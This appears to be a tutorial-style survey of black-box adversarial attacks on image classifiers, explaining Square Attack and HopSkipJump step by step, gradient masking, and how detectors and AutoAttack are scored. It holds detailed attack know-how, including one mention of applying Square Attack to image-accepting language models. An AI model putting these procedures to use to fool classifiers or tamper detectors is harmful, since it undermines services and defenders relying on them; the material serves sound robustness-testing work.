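# Square Attack, HopSkipJump and rotation-translation attacks as tests of detector robustness

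## What a detector does, what an attacker can see, and how a test is scored

Square Attack, HopSkipJump and the rotation-translation attack are three ways to make an image classifier give a wrong answer without knowing how it works internally. The attacker submits a picture and uses the classifier's answer to adjust the next one. Researchers devised these attacks for classifiers and now also use them to test detectors, which are programs that identify pictures someone has tampered with or generated by machine.

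An image classifier computes a score for every label in a fixed list, usually scaled so that the scores add up to 1, and returns the label with the highest score. A classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard test collection of small colour photographs of ten kinds of object, produces ten scores per picture. A query is one picture submitted and the answer received. Queries cost money, and online services limit how fast they accept them, so most tests give the attacker a query budget, which is the maximum number of queries per image.

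An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a model errs on it, although a person would still judge it correctly. No program can check the part about the person, so the formal definition puts a measurement in its place. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, write f<sub>k</sub>(x) for the score that picture x receives for class k. An altered picture x̂ is then an adversarial example for x, whose true class is y, if

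arg max<sub>k</sub> f<sub>k</sub>(x̂) ≠ y, ‖x̂ − x‖<sub>p</sub> ≤ ε, and x̂ is still a valid image.

This means that the top label is wrong, the change is no larger than a fixed ε, and every pixel value stays in its allowed range.

### How big is a small change?

The double bars stand for a norm, a rule that turns a list of changes into one number. If v<sub>i</sub> is the change to the i-th value in the picture, the ℓp norm is (Σ|v<sub>i</sub>|<sup>p</sup>)<sup>1/p</sup>. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, the ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change.

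A 32×32 colour picture consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, one each for the red, green and blue of every pixel. Suppose an attacker moves each number up or down by 8/255, a common budget on CIFAR-10 and a change that is hard to see. The perturbation has an ℓ∞ size of 8/255, or about 0.031, an ℓ2 size of √3,072 × 8/255, or about 1.74, and an ℓ1 size of 3,072 × 8/255, or about 96.4.

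A second perturbation turns one black pixel white and leaves the rest of the picture unchanged. Three numbers change by 1 each, which gives an ℓ∞ size of 1, an ℓ2 size of 1.73 and an ℓ1 size of 3. The two perturbations have almost the same ℓ2 size, but the first is 32 times larger in ℓ1 and the second is 32 times larger in ℓ∞. A value of ε is therefore meaningless without its norm, and a detector that handles one kind of perturbation may never have been exposed to the other.

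### What the attacker can see

Suppose a classifier scores a CIFAR-10 photograph of a ship 0.71 for ship and 0.19 for aeroplane, with the other eight classes sharing the rest. What the classifier returns for each query greatly affects how hard it is for an attacker to change the predicted class.

An attacker who has the weights can compute the gradient, which is how the scores would respond to a tiny change in each of the 3,072 numbers. One calculation gives a helpful direction for every pixel. The attacker changes the image slightly in that direction, recomputes the gradient and repeats. This is called white-box access. Few real attackers have it, and NIST (2025), the US standards institute, gives testing against a worst-case adversary as the main reason to study it in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning.

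A score-based attacker sees only the ten scores. The attacker brightens a small patch of sky and submits the picture again. The score for ship drops to 0.66 and the score for aeroplane rises to 0.23, so the right answer's lead shrinks from 0.52 to 0.43, and the attacker keeps the patch. If the lead had grown, the attacker would have discarded the patch and tried another. Progress is slower than with a gradient, but every query gives the attacker some information.

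A decision-based attacker sees only the label, which is "ship" both before and after the same patch is applied. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) defines a function S as the highest score for a wrong label minus the score for the right one. Here the patch moves S from −0.52 to −0.43, but the attacker can observe only its sign, which stays negative. The sign flips at the decision boundary, the set of inputs where the label changes, so a tiny alteration gives the attacker information only near that boundary. This limit is not crippling. According to NIST, recent black-box techniques, a term that covers both score-based and decision-based attacks, typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

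All of this concerns the attacker's access to the classifier. A test result is hard to interpret unless the paper specifies both that access and whether the attacker knows that a detector is used with the classifier.

### Three different things called detectors

An adversarial-example detector works alongside a classifier and flags inputs that look as if someone had altered them to cause an error. Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten detectors in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*. Some train a second neural network to tell natural pictures from adversarial ones, some look for statistical anomalies, and some blur the picture or add randomness to the network and check whether the classifier's answer changes. *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent detector that tries to reconstruct the classifier's intermediate calculations from its late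 ones and treats large errors concentrated in a few layers as suspicious.

Nearly all detectors finish by reducing the picture to one suspicion score and flagging it if the score passes a threshold. Yun and colleagues set their threshold using natural pictures only. To flag about 5% of natural inputs, one can score 99 of them and put the threshold at the 95th lowest score. The method needs no adversarial examples, so it can't guarantee how many the detector will catch.

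A synthetic-image detector instead judges whether a picture came from a camera or a generative model, so it is itself a classifier with two labels. An attacker starts with a generated picture and tries to make the detector label it "real", with no second program to get past. The same levels of access apply.

Stateful detectors examine the sequence of queries rather than each image alone. Black-box attacks submit long runs of nearly identical images, which ordinary customers rarely do, and Chen and colleagues noted that a service could treat such a run as fraud. An attacker who has a copy of the model does not send the service these queries, so stateful detectors cannot detect white-box attacks.

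Programs that locate objects in a picture and draw boxes around them also go by the name of detectors, but they are something else.

### Gradient masking

Testers with full access to a model still use black-box attacks because of gradient masking, a property that makes a model's gradients useless to an attacker without making the model robust.

Suppose a classifier first rounds every pixel value to one of eight brightness levels. A tiny change to a pixel almost never changes its rounded value, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere. A gradient-based attack stalls, and the tester records the defence as successful. But a change of 8/255 does alter the rounded values of some pixels, which changes the classifier's scores. An attack that tries changes of that size and checks the result doesn't need a gradient.

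Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, call the rounding case a shattered gradient. They describe two other forms of obfuscated gradient. Some defences randomise their calculations, which makes a single gradient misleading, and others use such long chains of calculation that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or becomes extremely large. Of nine defences at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the researchers broke six of these completely and one in part. One of the seven was LID, a method for detecting adversarial examples.

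Attacks that use no gradients provide an easy check on gradient-based attacks. An attacker who has the model's weights can ignore them and run a black-box attack, so white-box access can never be a disadvantage. If a black-box attack succeeds more often than a gradient-based one, the gradient-based attack missed adversarial examples, and the robustness measured with it was overestimated. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) therefore recommends trying at least one attack without gradients and one that sees only labels, and verifying that the gradient-free attacks succeed less often than the gradient-based ones.

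Failing the check is evidence against a defence, but passing it does not show that the defence is sound. Some black-box attacks estimate the gradient from small differences in the scores, and Andriushchenko and colleagues note that these attacks also fail against masking. Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs and said that they might not cover every case. Other researchers then began to treat the absence of all five as proof that a defence did not mask gradients, until Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) gave a counterexample in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*.

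### Robust accuracy

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under every perturbation the attacker is allowed to make. Nobody can try all of these perturbations, so the accuracy measured with a particular attack is only an upper bound, which a stronger attack may lower.

A system with a detector could avoid ever mislabeling an image by rejecting every input, so rejecting an untouched image has to count as an error. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) counts an image as safe if the system labels the untouched image correctly and either correctly labels or rejects each altered version within ε.

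He then proves that any detector robust in this sense at distance ε can be turned into a classifier that has no reject option and is just as robust at distance ε/2. This should make readers suspicious of good results. Given a picture altered by at most ε/2, the new classifier runs the detector and returns its label if the detector accepts the picture. If not, the classifier searches all pictures within ε/2 of the altered one for one that the detector accepts, and returns that picture's label. The search always succeeds, because the original is within ε/2 and the detector accepts it. The picture it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, and every accepted picture within that distance has the right label.

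The search is too slow for practical use, but it lets us convert a claim about a detector into a claim about a classifier. A detector with 90% robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10 implies a plain classifier with 90% robust accuracy at ε = 4/255. The best known classifiers at the time reached about 79%. Tramèr applied this conversion to 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied a classifier far more robust than any known. It is much more likely that those 12 detectors were tested too weakly than that they were as robust as claimed.

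### AUROC, and what it can hide

Many papers on detectors instead report AUROC, the probability that the detector gives a random adversarial input a higher suspicion score than a random natural one. An AUROC of 50% is chance, and 100% is perfect separation. AUROC can be computed without choosing a threshold, which makes it attractive, but a working detector needs one. Each threshold gives a true-positive rate (TPR, the share of adversarial inputs flagged) and a false-positive rate (FPR, the share of natural inputs flagged by mistake). Papers often also report the FPR at 95% TPR, which is the share of natural inputs wrongly flagged when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of adversarial ones.

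Here are suspicion scores for ten natural and ten adversarial pictures, again invented.

Natural: 5, 12, 18, 22, 27, 31, 36, 44, 52, 71

Adversarial: 20, 48, 63, 68, 75, 80, 84, 88, 93, 97

There are 100 ways to pair a natural picture with an adversarial one. The adversarial picture has the higher score in 89 of them, so the AUROC is 89%, which looks respectable. The thresholds tell a different story:

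| Flag every score of at least | Adversarial caught | Natural wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 63 | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 48 | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| 20 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

With only ten adversarial pictures, catching 95% means catching all ten, and the FPR at 95% TPR is 70%. No one could run a service that rejects seven in ten clean pictures. One adversarial picture with a score of 20 causes most of these false positives. It lowers the AUROC by only seven points, but an attacker who learns to make more pictures like it has beaten the detector.

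False alarms can also far outnumber catches at the less strict thresholds. At the rates in the second row, if one incoming picture in 100 is adversarial, then out of 10,000 pictures the detector catches 80 of the 100 adversarial ones and flags 990 of the 9,900 natural ones, about twelve false alarms for every catch. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports nearly the same ratio in another field, where a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 gave 12.2 false alerts for each true one when attacks made up 2% of cases.

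Real image detectors also show the gap. In *MEAD*, Granese, Picot and colleagues (2022) tested LID on small rotations and shifts of CIFAR-10 pictures and measured an AUROC of 88.0% but an FPR of 58.1% at 95% TPR. For MagNet, another detector, the figures on handwritten digits were 86.9% and 74.3%. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.982 against a standard gradient-based attack and 0.888 against a score-based one. The 0.888 is therefore not enough to tell whether the detector would be usable against the score-based attack.

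*Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025), on finding poisoned training images, prefers AUROC because it is hard in practice to set a threshold that catches exactly 95% of them. That is fair, but it is a better argument for fixing the false-positive rate, which a defender can estimate from natural images alone. Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting at least the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate. Their results support this, since two of the ten detectors they tested worked well on handwritten digits but needed a 40% false-positive rate on CIFAR-10 to catch 70% of the attacks.

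AUROC also doesn't measure how often an attack succeeds. Granese and colleagues, for example, discard every altered picture that fails to fool the classifier before they score the detector. A detector can therefore score very poorly against an attack that succeeds on only a few images, even though the attack barely lowers the robust accuracy of the whole system.

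## Square Attack: random search using class scores

Square Attack changes one square patch of an image at a time and keeps the change only if it reduces the gap between the correct class's score and the highest score among the other classes. Andriushchenko and colleagues designed it as a score-based attack, and many robustness tests still use it.

### The margin loss and the search loop

The lead that the attack tries to shrink is called the margin loss:

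L(x̂) = f<sub>y</sub>(x̂) − max<sub>k≠y</sub> f<sub>k</sub>(x̂)

The loss is the score of the true class minus the highest score among the other classes. For the ship photograph, it is 0.52. The loss becomes negative when another class scores higher than "ship". *Dashed Line Defense* (2026), which proposes a defense against score-based attacks, counts an attack as successful when the loss changes sign in this way.

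Square Attack lowers the loss by random search, a method that amounts to guessing and checking. Each round has four steps:

1. Choose a random square and a random change of colour for it.
2. Project the altered picture onto the allowed region, which means moving it back to where the change is within ε and every pixel value is between 0 and 1.
3. Submit the picture and compute the loss from the scores that come back.
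4. Keep the new picture if its loss is the lowest so far. Otherwise go back to the previous one.

The rounds continue until the loss drops below zero or the query budget runs out. A bad guess uses up one query but has no other effect.

The main alternative to random search is to estimate the gradient from differences in the scores. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) lists gradient estimation and random search as the two common approaches. Estimation can take many queries because pictures contain so many numbers. Classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, often take pictures of 224×224 pixels with three color values each, or 150,528 numbers. Changing them one at a time would take 150,528 queries for a single gradient. Practical attacks instead average over random directions, which takes fewer queries but gives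 a noisier estimate.

### The ℓ∞ version

Under an ℓ∞ limit, each red, green and blue value in the image can change by up to ε, regardless of how much the others change. Square Attack therefore changes every value by the full ε from the start. It covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide and randomly chooses +ε or −ε for the red, green and blue of each stripe. At ε = 8/255, a stripe might gain 8 of the 255 brightness steps in red and lose 8 in green and blue, which gives it a faint reddish tint.

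Each later update picks a square, its position and a sign for each colour channel, then adds 2ε with that sign to the channel throughout the square. The step is twice the allowance ε so that it can move a perturbation from one limit to the other. If the sign is positive, a perturbation of −ε becomes +ε, while one already at +ε becomes +3ε and the projection brings it back to +ε. Each channel therefore ends up at the limit with the chosen sign throughout the square, whatever its previous values. A step of ε would only move a perturbation from −ε to 0.

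Square Attack searches only perturbations whose values are all +ε or −ε. These are the corners of the ℓ∞ ball, which for a CIFAR-10 image is a cube in 3,072 dimensions. The exceptions are pixels near black or white, because pixel values must stay between 0 and 1. A value of 0.01 can fall by only 0.01, however large ε is.

For a linear classifier, the search can ignore the inside of the cube without missing the best perturbation. The loss changes by a weighted sum of the perturbation's values, so the best choice for each value is always one of its two extremes. Neural networks aren't linear, but *Superpixel Attack* (2025) notes that attacks mostly succeed even on the boundary of the allowed region, which is why the earlier Parsimonious attack also searched only there.

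Here is an example run on a grey 4×4-pixel picture in which every pixel has brightness 0.5. It uses ε = 0.1 and squares of side 2. A plus marks a pixel raised to 0.6, and a minus marks one lowered to 0.4. The losses are invented.

| | Striped start | Update 1 (kept) | Update 2 (discarded) | Update 3 (kept) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | + − − + | + + + + | + + + + | + + + + |
| Row 2 | + − − + | + + + + | + + − − | + + + + |
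| Row 3 | + − − + | + − − + | + − − − | − − − + |
| Row 4 | + − − + | + − − + | + − − + | − − − + |
| Loss | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.36 | −0.02 |

Update 1 brightens the middle two pixels of the top two rows, and all four change because all were dark. Update 2 darkens a square at the right of rows 2 and 3. One pixel in the square is already at 0.4, so the update takes it to 0.2 and the projection returns it to 0.4. The loss rises from 0.31 to 0.36, so the attack discards the update. Update 3 starts from the picture after update 1 and darkens the bottom left corner, where only two of the four pixels were bright. The loss falls below zero, so the attack stops after four queries, including the one for the stripes.

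### How large the squares are

The attacker sets one parameter, p, the share of the picture's pixels that an update covers at the start. For a picture w pixels wide, the side of the square is the whole number nearest to √(p·w²), and at least 1. With a budget of 10,000 queries, Andriushchenko and colleagues halve p after updates 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000. For a 32×32 picture and a starting p of 0.05, this gives:

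| Updates | p | √(p × 1,024) | Side of square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 0.05 | 7.16 | 7 |
| 11–50 | 0.025 | 5.06 | 5 |
| 51–200 | 0.0125 | 3.58 | 4 |
| 201–1,000 | 0.00625 | 2.53 | 3 |
| 1,001–2,000 | 0.003125 | 1.79 | 2 |
| 2,001 onwards | 0.0015625 or less | 1.26 or less | 1 |

The early updates make coarse changes and the later ones refine them. A square of side 7 has 26 × 26 = 676 possible positions and eight combinations of signs, so there are 5,408 possible updates. If the attack chose a separate sign for each of the 147 numbers in the square, each position would have 2<sup>147</sup> possible updates.

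Implementations of the attack shrink the squares on different schedules, so "Square Attack with 5,000 queries" can mean two rather different searches. Torchattacks, a library of attack code, has an extra halving after update 500, so in the example above its squares would shrink to one pixel after update 1,000 instead of 2,000. By default it starts at p = 0.8, allows 5,000 queries and compresses the schedule to fit them. With these defaults, its squares on CIFAR-10 shrink from side 29 to a single pixel. A copy of the AutoAttack test suite on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and code, also uses p = 0.8 and 5,000 queries but doesn't compress the schedule. With the same halving points, its squares never get smaller than side 3.

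The exact halving points probably don't matter much. Wang (2022), in *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis*, tried two other lists of them on ImageNet classifiers. On one classifier, the average rose from 218 queries to 236 with one list and 272 with the other, and the failure rate hardly changed. Wang also tried placing several squares in each update. Using sixteen nearly doubled the average, to 431 queries, and the attack failed slightly more often. This is likely in part because the attack must accept or reject all sixteen together, so it can reject good squares along with bad ones.

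### The ℓ2 version

An ℓ2 limit applies to the sum of the squared changes across the whole picture, so an attack that has reached the limit can change one place more only by changing another less.

Each update picks two windows of the same size at random. It erases the perturbation in one and adds that window's share of the budget to the other. Suppose ε = 0.5 and the attack has used its full budget of 0.25 in squared changes, with 0.01 in window A and 0.03 in window B. The update resets B to the original picture and raises A to 0.04. The ℓ2 size of the change in A doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, and the total stays at 0.25. Sometimes clipping to valid pixel values leaves part of the budget unused, and the next update can use that as well. In colour pictures the attack does this separately for each channel.

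The attack adds a pattern to whatever is already in window A and rescales the result to the available budget. The pattern has two halves with opposite signs, each strongest in the middle. In the Torchattacks code, each half is a sum of centred blocks with heights of 1 on the middle pixel, 1/4 on the 3×3 block around it, 1/9 on the 5×5 block and so on. With three blocks, the total height is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 = 1.36 in the middle and 0.11 at the rim. The starting perturbation is a grid of 25 such patterns, scaled to a total size of ε.

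*Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021), a survey of 20 black-box attacks, explains that the attack makes peaks because classifiers react more strongly to large local changes than to small scattered ones. Under an ℓ∞ limit the attack can't make such peaks, because no number may change by more than ε.

### Why squares work

Most image classifiers of the time were convolutional networks. Their first layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the picture. At each position, it multiplies the pixels under the filter by the weights and adds the results. Later layers do the same with the output of earlier ones.

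If the filter covers 3×3 pixels and the attacker may change 36 pixels, a 6×6 square of changed pixels fills the filter's window at 4 × 4 = 16 positions. A 3×12 strip fills it at only 10 positions, and 36 isolated pixels never fill it. Isolated pixels touch more windows, but they change only one of the nine numbers in each. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that, for a given number of changed pixels, a square or the shape closest to it fills the most windows.

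This makes squares a sensible guess, but it doesn't prove they are the best choice. For example, a filter that detects edges has weights that add up to zero, so adding the same amount to all nine pixels leaves its output unchanged. The ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces parts of a method one at a time, is better evidence. It tested the attack on ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, with ImageNet images. A version that changed scattered pixels with independent signs needed 401 queries on average, while the final attack needed 73. Most of the reduction came from gathering the pixels into a square, and most of the rest came from using one sign per channel.

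Later work also suggests that the squares matter more than the simple random search used to place them. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025) describes a perturbation by the position and size of each square and uses other optimisation methods to choose these values. This description gave higher success rates with fewer queries than the others in the study.

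### What the convergence result covers

Andriushchenko and colleagues also prove a theorem about random search. Write g(x) for the loss of picture x and δ for a random update that averages to zero. Assume that g is smooth, so that its gradient ∇g changes at a limited rate M. Then

g(x + δ) ≤ g(x) + ⟨∇g(x), δ⟩ + (M/2)‖δ‖²,

where the angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. The middle term is as likely to help as to hurt, but the attack throws away updates that raise the loss. In each round the loss therefore falls on average by at least

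½ E|⟨∇g(x), δ⟩| − (M/2) E‖δ‖²,

where E stands for the average over random updates. Shrinking the updates by a factor of ten shrinks the first term by ten and the second by a hundred. Small enough updates therefore make progress as long as the first term isn't zero. The theorem concludes that over T rounds, with updates scaled in proportion to 1/√T, the smallest expected gradient along the way shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T. The search gets close to a point where the loss is flat, though that point need not be an adversarial example.

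The proof requires the first term to be reasonably large for any gradient direction. This holds for squares in which every number has an independent sign, but not for squares with one sign per channel. Suppose the gradient in a 2×2 square is +1 and −1 in the top row and −1 and +1 in the bottom row. A uniform update of size s then gives s(1 − 1 − 1 + 1) = 0. If the gradient has this checkerboard pattern over the whole picture, every uniform 2×2 update gives zero.

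So the theorem doesn't cover the attack that people run, and it leaves out the projection step. The version it covers needed about twice as many queries in the ablation, so the evidence for Square Attack is experimental.

### The experiments of 2020

The main experiment used three convolutional networks for ImageNet, an ℓ∞ limit of ε = 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries per picture. Wang later repeated it with 1,000 pictures and compared the attack with three that estimate gradients. The table shows the share of pictures on which each attack failed, followed by the average number of queries.

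| Attack | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16-BN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack, 2020 | 0.3%, 197 | 0.0%, 73 | 0.0%, 31 |
| Square Attack, Wang | 0.5%, 217 | 0.0%, 78 | 0.0%, 31 |
| ZO-signSGD, Wang | 10.6%, 927 | 7.8%, 887 | 2.2%, 687 |
| Bandits, Wang | 8.4%, 1,339 | 3.4%, 854 | 4.6%, 596 |
| NES, Wang | 13.2%, 1,763 | 8.7%, 1,335 | 6.5%, 918 |

The repeat agrees closely with the original. On VGG-16-BN the median in 2020 was a single query, so the stripes alone fooled the network on at least half of the pictures. The three rival attacks in Wang's comparison were not the strongest available. *RobustBlack* (2024), a study of black-box attacks on modern defences, reports a smaller saving against the best earlier attacks, a factor of 1.8 to 3. These networks also had no defence, and ε = 0.05 is a loose limit.

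An experiment on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, is more informative for testing defences. The target was a classifier trained to resist ℓ∞ perturbations, but the attacks used an ℓ2 limit of 2.5. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard white-box attack, repeatedly moves the picture a fixed distance along the gradient and projects it back into the allowed region. PGD with 100 random restarts left a robust accuracy of 36.0%, while Square Attack left 2.4%, a clear sign of gradient masking.

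### Its place in AutoAttack

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a test designed to catch such cases without tuning by the tester. AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts a picture as robust only if all of them fail. One is Square Attack, which is allowed 5,000 queries. The other three use gradients. Two are versions of APGD, a form of PGD that halves its step size when progress stalls, and the third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that produces an error.

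The two versions of APGD differ in the loss they use. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is −log p<sub>y</sub>, where p<sub>y</sub> is the probability that the classifier gives to the true class. Multiply all of a classifier's raw scores by 1,000 and every label stays the same, but p<sub>y</sub> gets so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. Croce and Hein therefore added the difference of logits ratio (DLR), computed from the raw scores z:

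DLR = −(z<sub>y</sub> − max<sub>i≠y</sub> z<sub>i</sub>) / (z<sub>first</sub> − z<sub>third</sub>)

The numerator is the margin loss and the denominator is the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so the factor of 1,000 cancels. Square Attack doesn't need this normalization if it works from raw scores, because it checks only whether the margin fell, and multiplying every margin by the same positive number doesn't change that.

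Croce and Hein tested 49 models without random components. For all but one, they measured lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the difference was more than 10 points. The table uses five of these models to show what Square Attack contributes. It labels each model by its paper's first author and gives accuracy in per cent under ℓ∞ attacks.

| Model | No attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
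|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon, CIFAR-10 | 89.69 | 61.74 | 59.54 | 60.12 | 66.63 | 59.53 |
| Madry, MNIST | 98.53 | 90.57 | 90.57 | 93.69 | 88.56 | 88.50 |
| Atzmon, CIFAR-10 | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 |
| Xiao, CIFAR-10 | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |
| Chan, CIFAR-10 | 93.79 | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 |

Carmon's model is typical in that its gradients are informative, and Square Attack trails the best gradient attack on it by seven points. On Atzmon's model, the cross-entropy attack finds almost no adversarial examples, but Square Attack shows without using gradients that this result overestimates the model's robustness. On Xiao's model, Square Attack is the strongest of the four attacks by 12 points, while FAB finds no adversarial examples. Square Attack was also the strongest on all nine MNIST models.

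A paper that reports only Square Attack can greatly overestimate a model's robustness. Chan's model, for example, has a robust accuracy of 71% under Square Attack, but its true robust accuracy is close to zero.

Square Attack is also less effective against classifiers with random components. If the scores vary between identical queries, random variation can look like an improvement. Croce and Hein therefore accepted an update only if it lowered the average loss over 20 queries, and they cut the search to 1,000 iterations to save time. Even so, one such model kept 79.32% accuracy under Square Attack, compared with 11.69% under APGD with cross-entropy.

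### What it adds now

*Less is More?* (Melis, Scionis and colleagues, 2025) measured how much each part of AutoAttack still contributes. It ran the attacks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures and four defended models in the usual order, in which each attack receives only the pictures that survived the earlier ones. On the three models with no known gradient masking, Square Attack raised the success rate by at most 0.1 points and roughly doubled the computation. For one of them, the average number of passes through the network per picture rose from 3,290 to 6,683. On the fourth model, which relied on obfuscated gradients, Square Attack raised the success rate by about ten points, in one configuration from 75.6% to 86.5%.

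Melis and colleagues conclude that the extra computation isn't worthwhile for standard robust models. That is reasonable when a model is already known to have useful gradients, but a tester facing a new defence doesn't yet know whether its gradients are useful.

One of the three unmasked models was a vision transformer, a newer type of network that cuts the picture into patches and computes how they relate to one another, so the argument about convolutional filters doesn't directly apply to it. The result doesn't show that squares fail on transformers, or how well Square Attack does alone, because the attack received only the pictures that FAB and two versions of APGD had failed to break. *Black-box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions* (2025) extends the method beyond classifiers. It uses the same squares against language models that accept images, and replaces the score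 with the model's answer about which of two inputs is better.

Newer score-based attacks mostly change the shape of the update or the goal. *Superpixel Attack* replaces squares with regions that follow the image's contents. BruSLe limits the number of changed pixels instead of the size of each change, and learns which pixels are worth changing. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) describes it as the state of the art for sparse attacks. A defence that holds against Square Attack may never have been tested against such sparse perturbations. *RobustBlack* says that random search may be inefficient for targeted attacks, where the attacker wants one particular wrong label.

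*Random Logit Scaling* proposes a defence that multiplies the raw scores by a random factor before the classifier returns them. Suppose an update lowers the margin from 4.0 to 3.8. If the defence multiplies the first margin by 0.9 and the second by 1.1, the attacker sees the margin rise from 3.6 to 4.18 and rejects a useful update. If the factor changes with every query, the attacker could counter this by averaging repeated answers, but that would take many times more queries. The same positive factor applies to every class, so the top label never changes, and an attack that uses only the label is unaffected.

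## HopSkipJump: following the decision boundary using labels alone

HopSkipJump works against a classifier that returns only a label. It starts from a picture that the classifier already gets wrong, which may look nothing like the original, and moves it towards the original while keeping the label wrong. Square Attack, by contrast, fixes how much a picture may change and looks for an error within that limit.

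### Shrinking a distance instead of filling a budget

Let φ(x̂) be the answer to a query, counted as 1 if the altered picture x̂ gets a wrong label and −1 if it gets the right one. Chen and colleagues state the attacker's problem as

minimise ‖x̂ − x‖ subject to φ(x̂) = 1.

The starting picture depends on the goal. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong label, so the attacker mixes the original with random noise and raises the share of noise until the label changes. A targeted attack wants one particular wrong label and starts from a photograph of that class. (The short summary of the algorithm in the paper has these two the wrong way round, but the experiments use them as described here.)

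HopSkipJump starts from a picture that is already misclassified, so it almost always "succeeds", and its success rate is meaningless without a limit on the distance from the original picture. Testers record the final distance for each picture and count how many fall below ε. One run therefore gives a success rate for every ε, while Square Attack has to run again for each one. But if HopSkipJump stops early, its output may still be visibly noisy, and catching such pictures doesn't show that a detector can catch small perturbations.

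Starting from a misclassified image was an idea from Boundary Attack, which Brendel and colleagues published in 2018. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes the attack as moving along the decision boundary toward the original image in random steps. It keeps a step if the label stays wrong and discards it otherwise. Chen and colleagues considered this wasteful, because a step that restores the right label also gives the attacker information about where the boundary lies. HopSkipJump uses the labels from both failed and successful probes.

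### One iteration

Each iteration has three parts:

1. **Find the boundary.** The attacker mixes the current picture with the original half and half and submits the result. If the label is still wrong, the boundary lies closer to the original, and if not, it lies further away. Each answer halves the interval that remains. The search stops on the wrong-label side, just short of the boundary.
2. **Estimate a direction.** The attacker adds many tiny random perturbations to this boundary picture, submits each result, and combines the answers into an estimate of the direction that leads most directly into the wrong-label region.
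3. **Jump.** The attacker moves in that direction. At iteration t, the first step to try is the current distance from the original divided by √t. If the picture lands where the label is right again, the attacker halves the step until the label is wrong.

A "picture" of two numbers shows how the loop makes progress even though the jump often takes the picture further from the original. The original is at (0, 0), and the classifier is wrong whenever the first number is above 1, so the nearest point on the boundary is (1, 0), at a distance of 1. Suppose the first search reaches the boundary at (1, 3) and the direction estimates are perfect.

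| Iteration | Boundary picture | Distance from original | Step | After the jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 3) | 3.16 | 3.16 | (4.16, 3) |
| 2 | (1, 0.72) | 1.23 | 0.87 | (1.87, 0.72) |
| 3 | (1, 0.39) | 1.07 | 0.62 | (1.62, 0.39) |
| 4 | (1, 0.24) | 1.03 | 0.51 | (1.51, 0.24) |

The first jump lands at (4.16, 3), but the straight line from there back to the original crosses the boundary at a much closer point. The loop never checks that the distance to the original has fallen, so the distance can rise for a round if the direction estimate is poor.

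For an ℓ∞ limit, the attacker moves every pixel value by the same amount, using only the signs of the gradient estimate. To return to the boundary, the attacker then clips the changes to a narrower and narrower band around the original image instead of blending it with the adversarial image.

### Why yes-or-no answers reveal a direction only near the boundary

S, as before, is the highest score for a wrong label minus the score for the right one, and the attacker sees only its sign. Let z be the current picture, u a random direction of length 1, and δ the small size of a probe. Then

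S(z + δu) ≈ S(z) + δ⟨∇S(z), u⟩.

On the boundary, S(z) is zero, so the sign of the answer is the sign of ⟨∇S(z), u⟩. The label therefore shows whether u points at least partly along the gradient ("wrong label") or against it ("right label"). Away from the boundary, S(z) outweighs the gradient term, and probes in every direction get the same answer.

The point z has to be very near the boundary. In 3,072 dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the gradient, so a probe of size δ typically moves towards or away from the boundary by only δ/√3,072, or about δ/55. If z lies that far inside the wrong-label region, about 16% of probes cross the boundary. At three times that depth, about one in 740 crosses, and at five times, about three in ten million.

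Chen and colleagues match the probe size δ to the tolerance of the binary search. In the ℓ2 version, for a picture with d numbers, the search stops once the interval is smaller than d<sup>−3/2</sup> times its starting length, and δ is 1/d of that starting length. A typical probe then moves δ/√d towards or away from the boundary, which equals the search tolerance. The attacker can therefore expect a fair share of probes to land on each side, though often not an equal share, because the search always stops on the wrong-label side.

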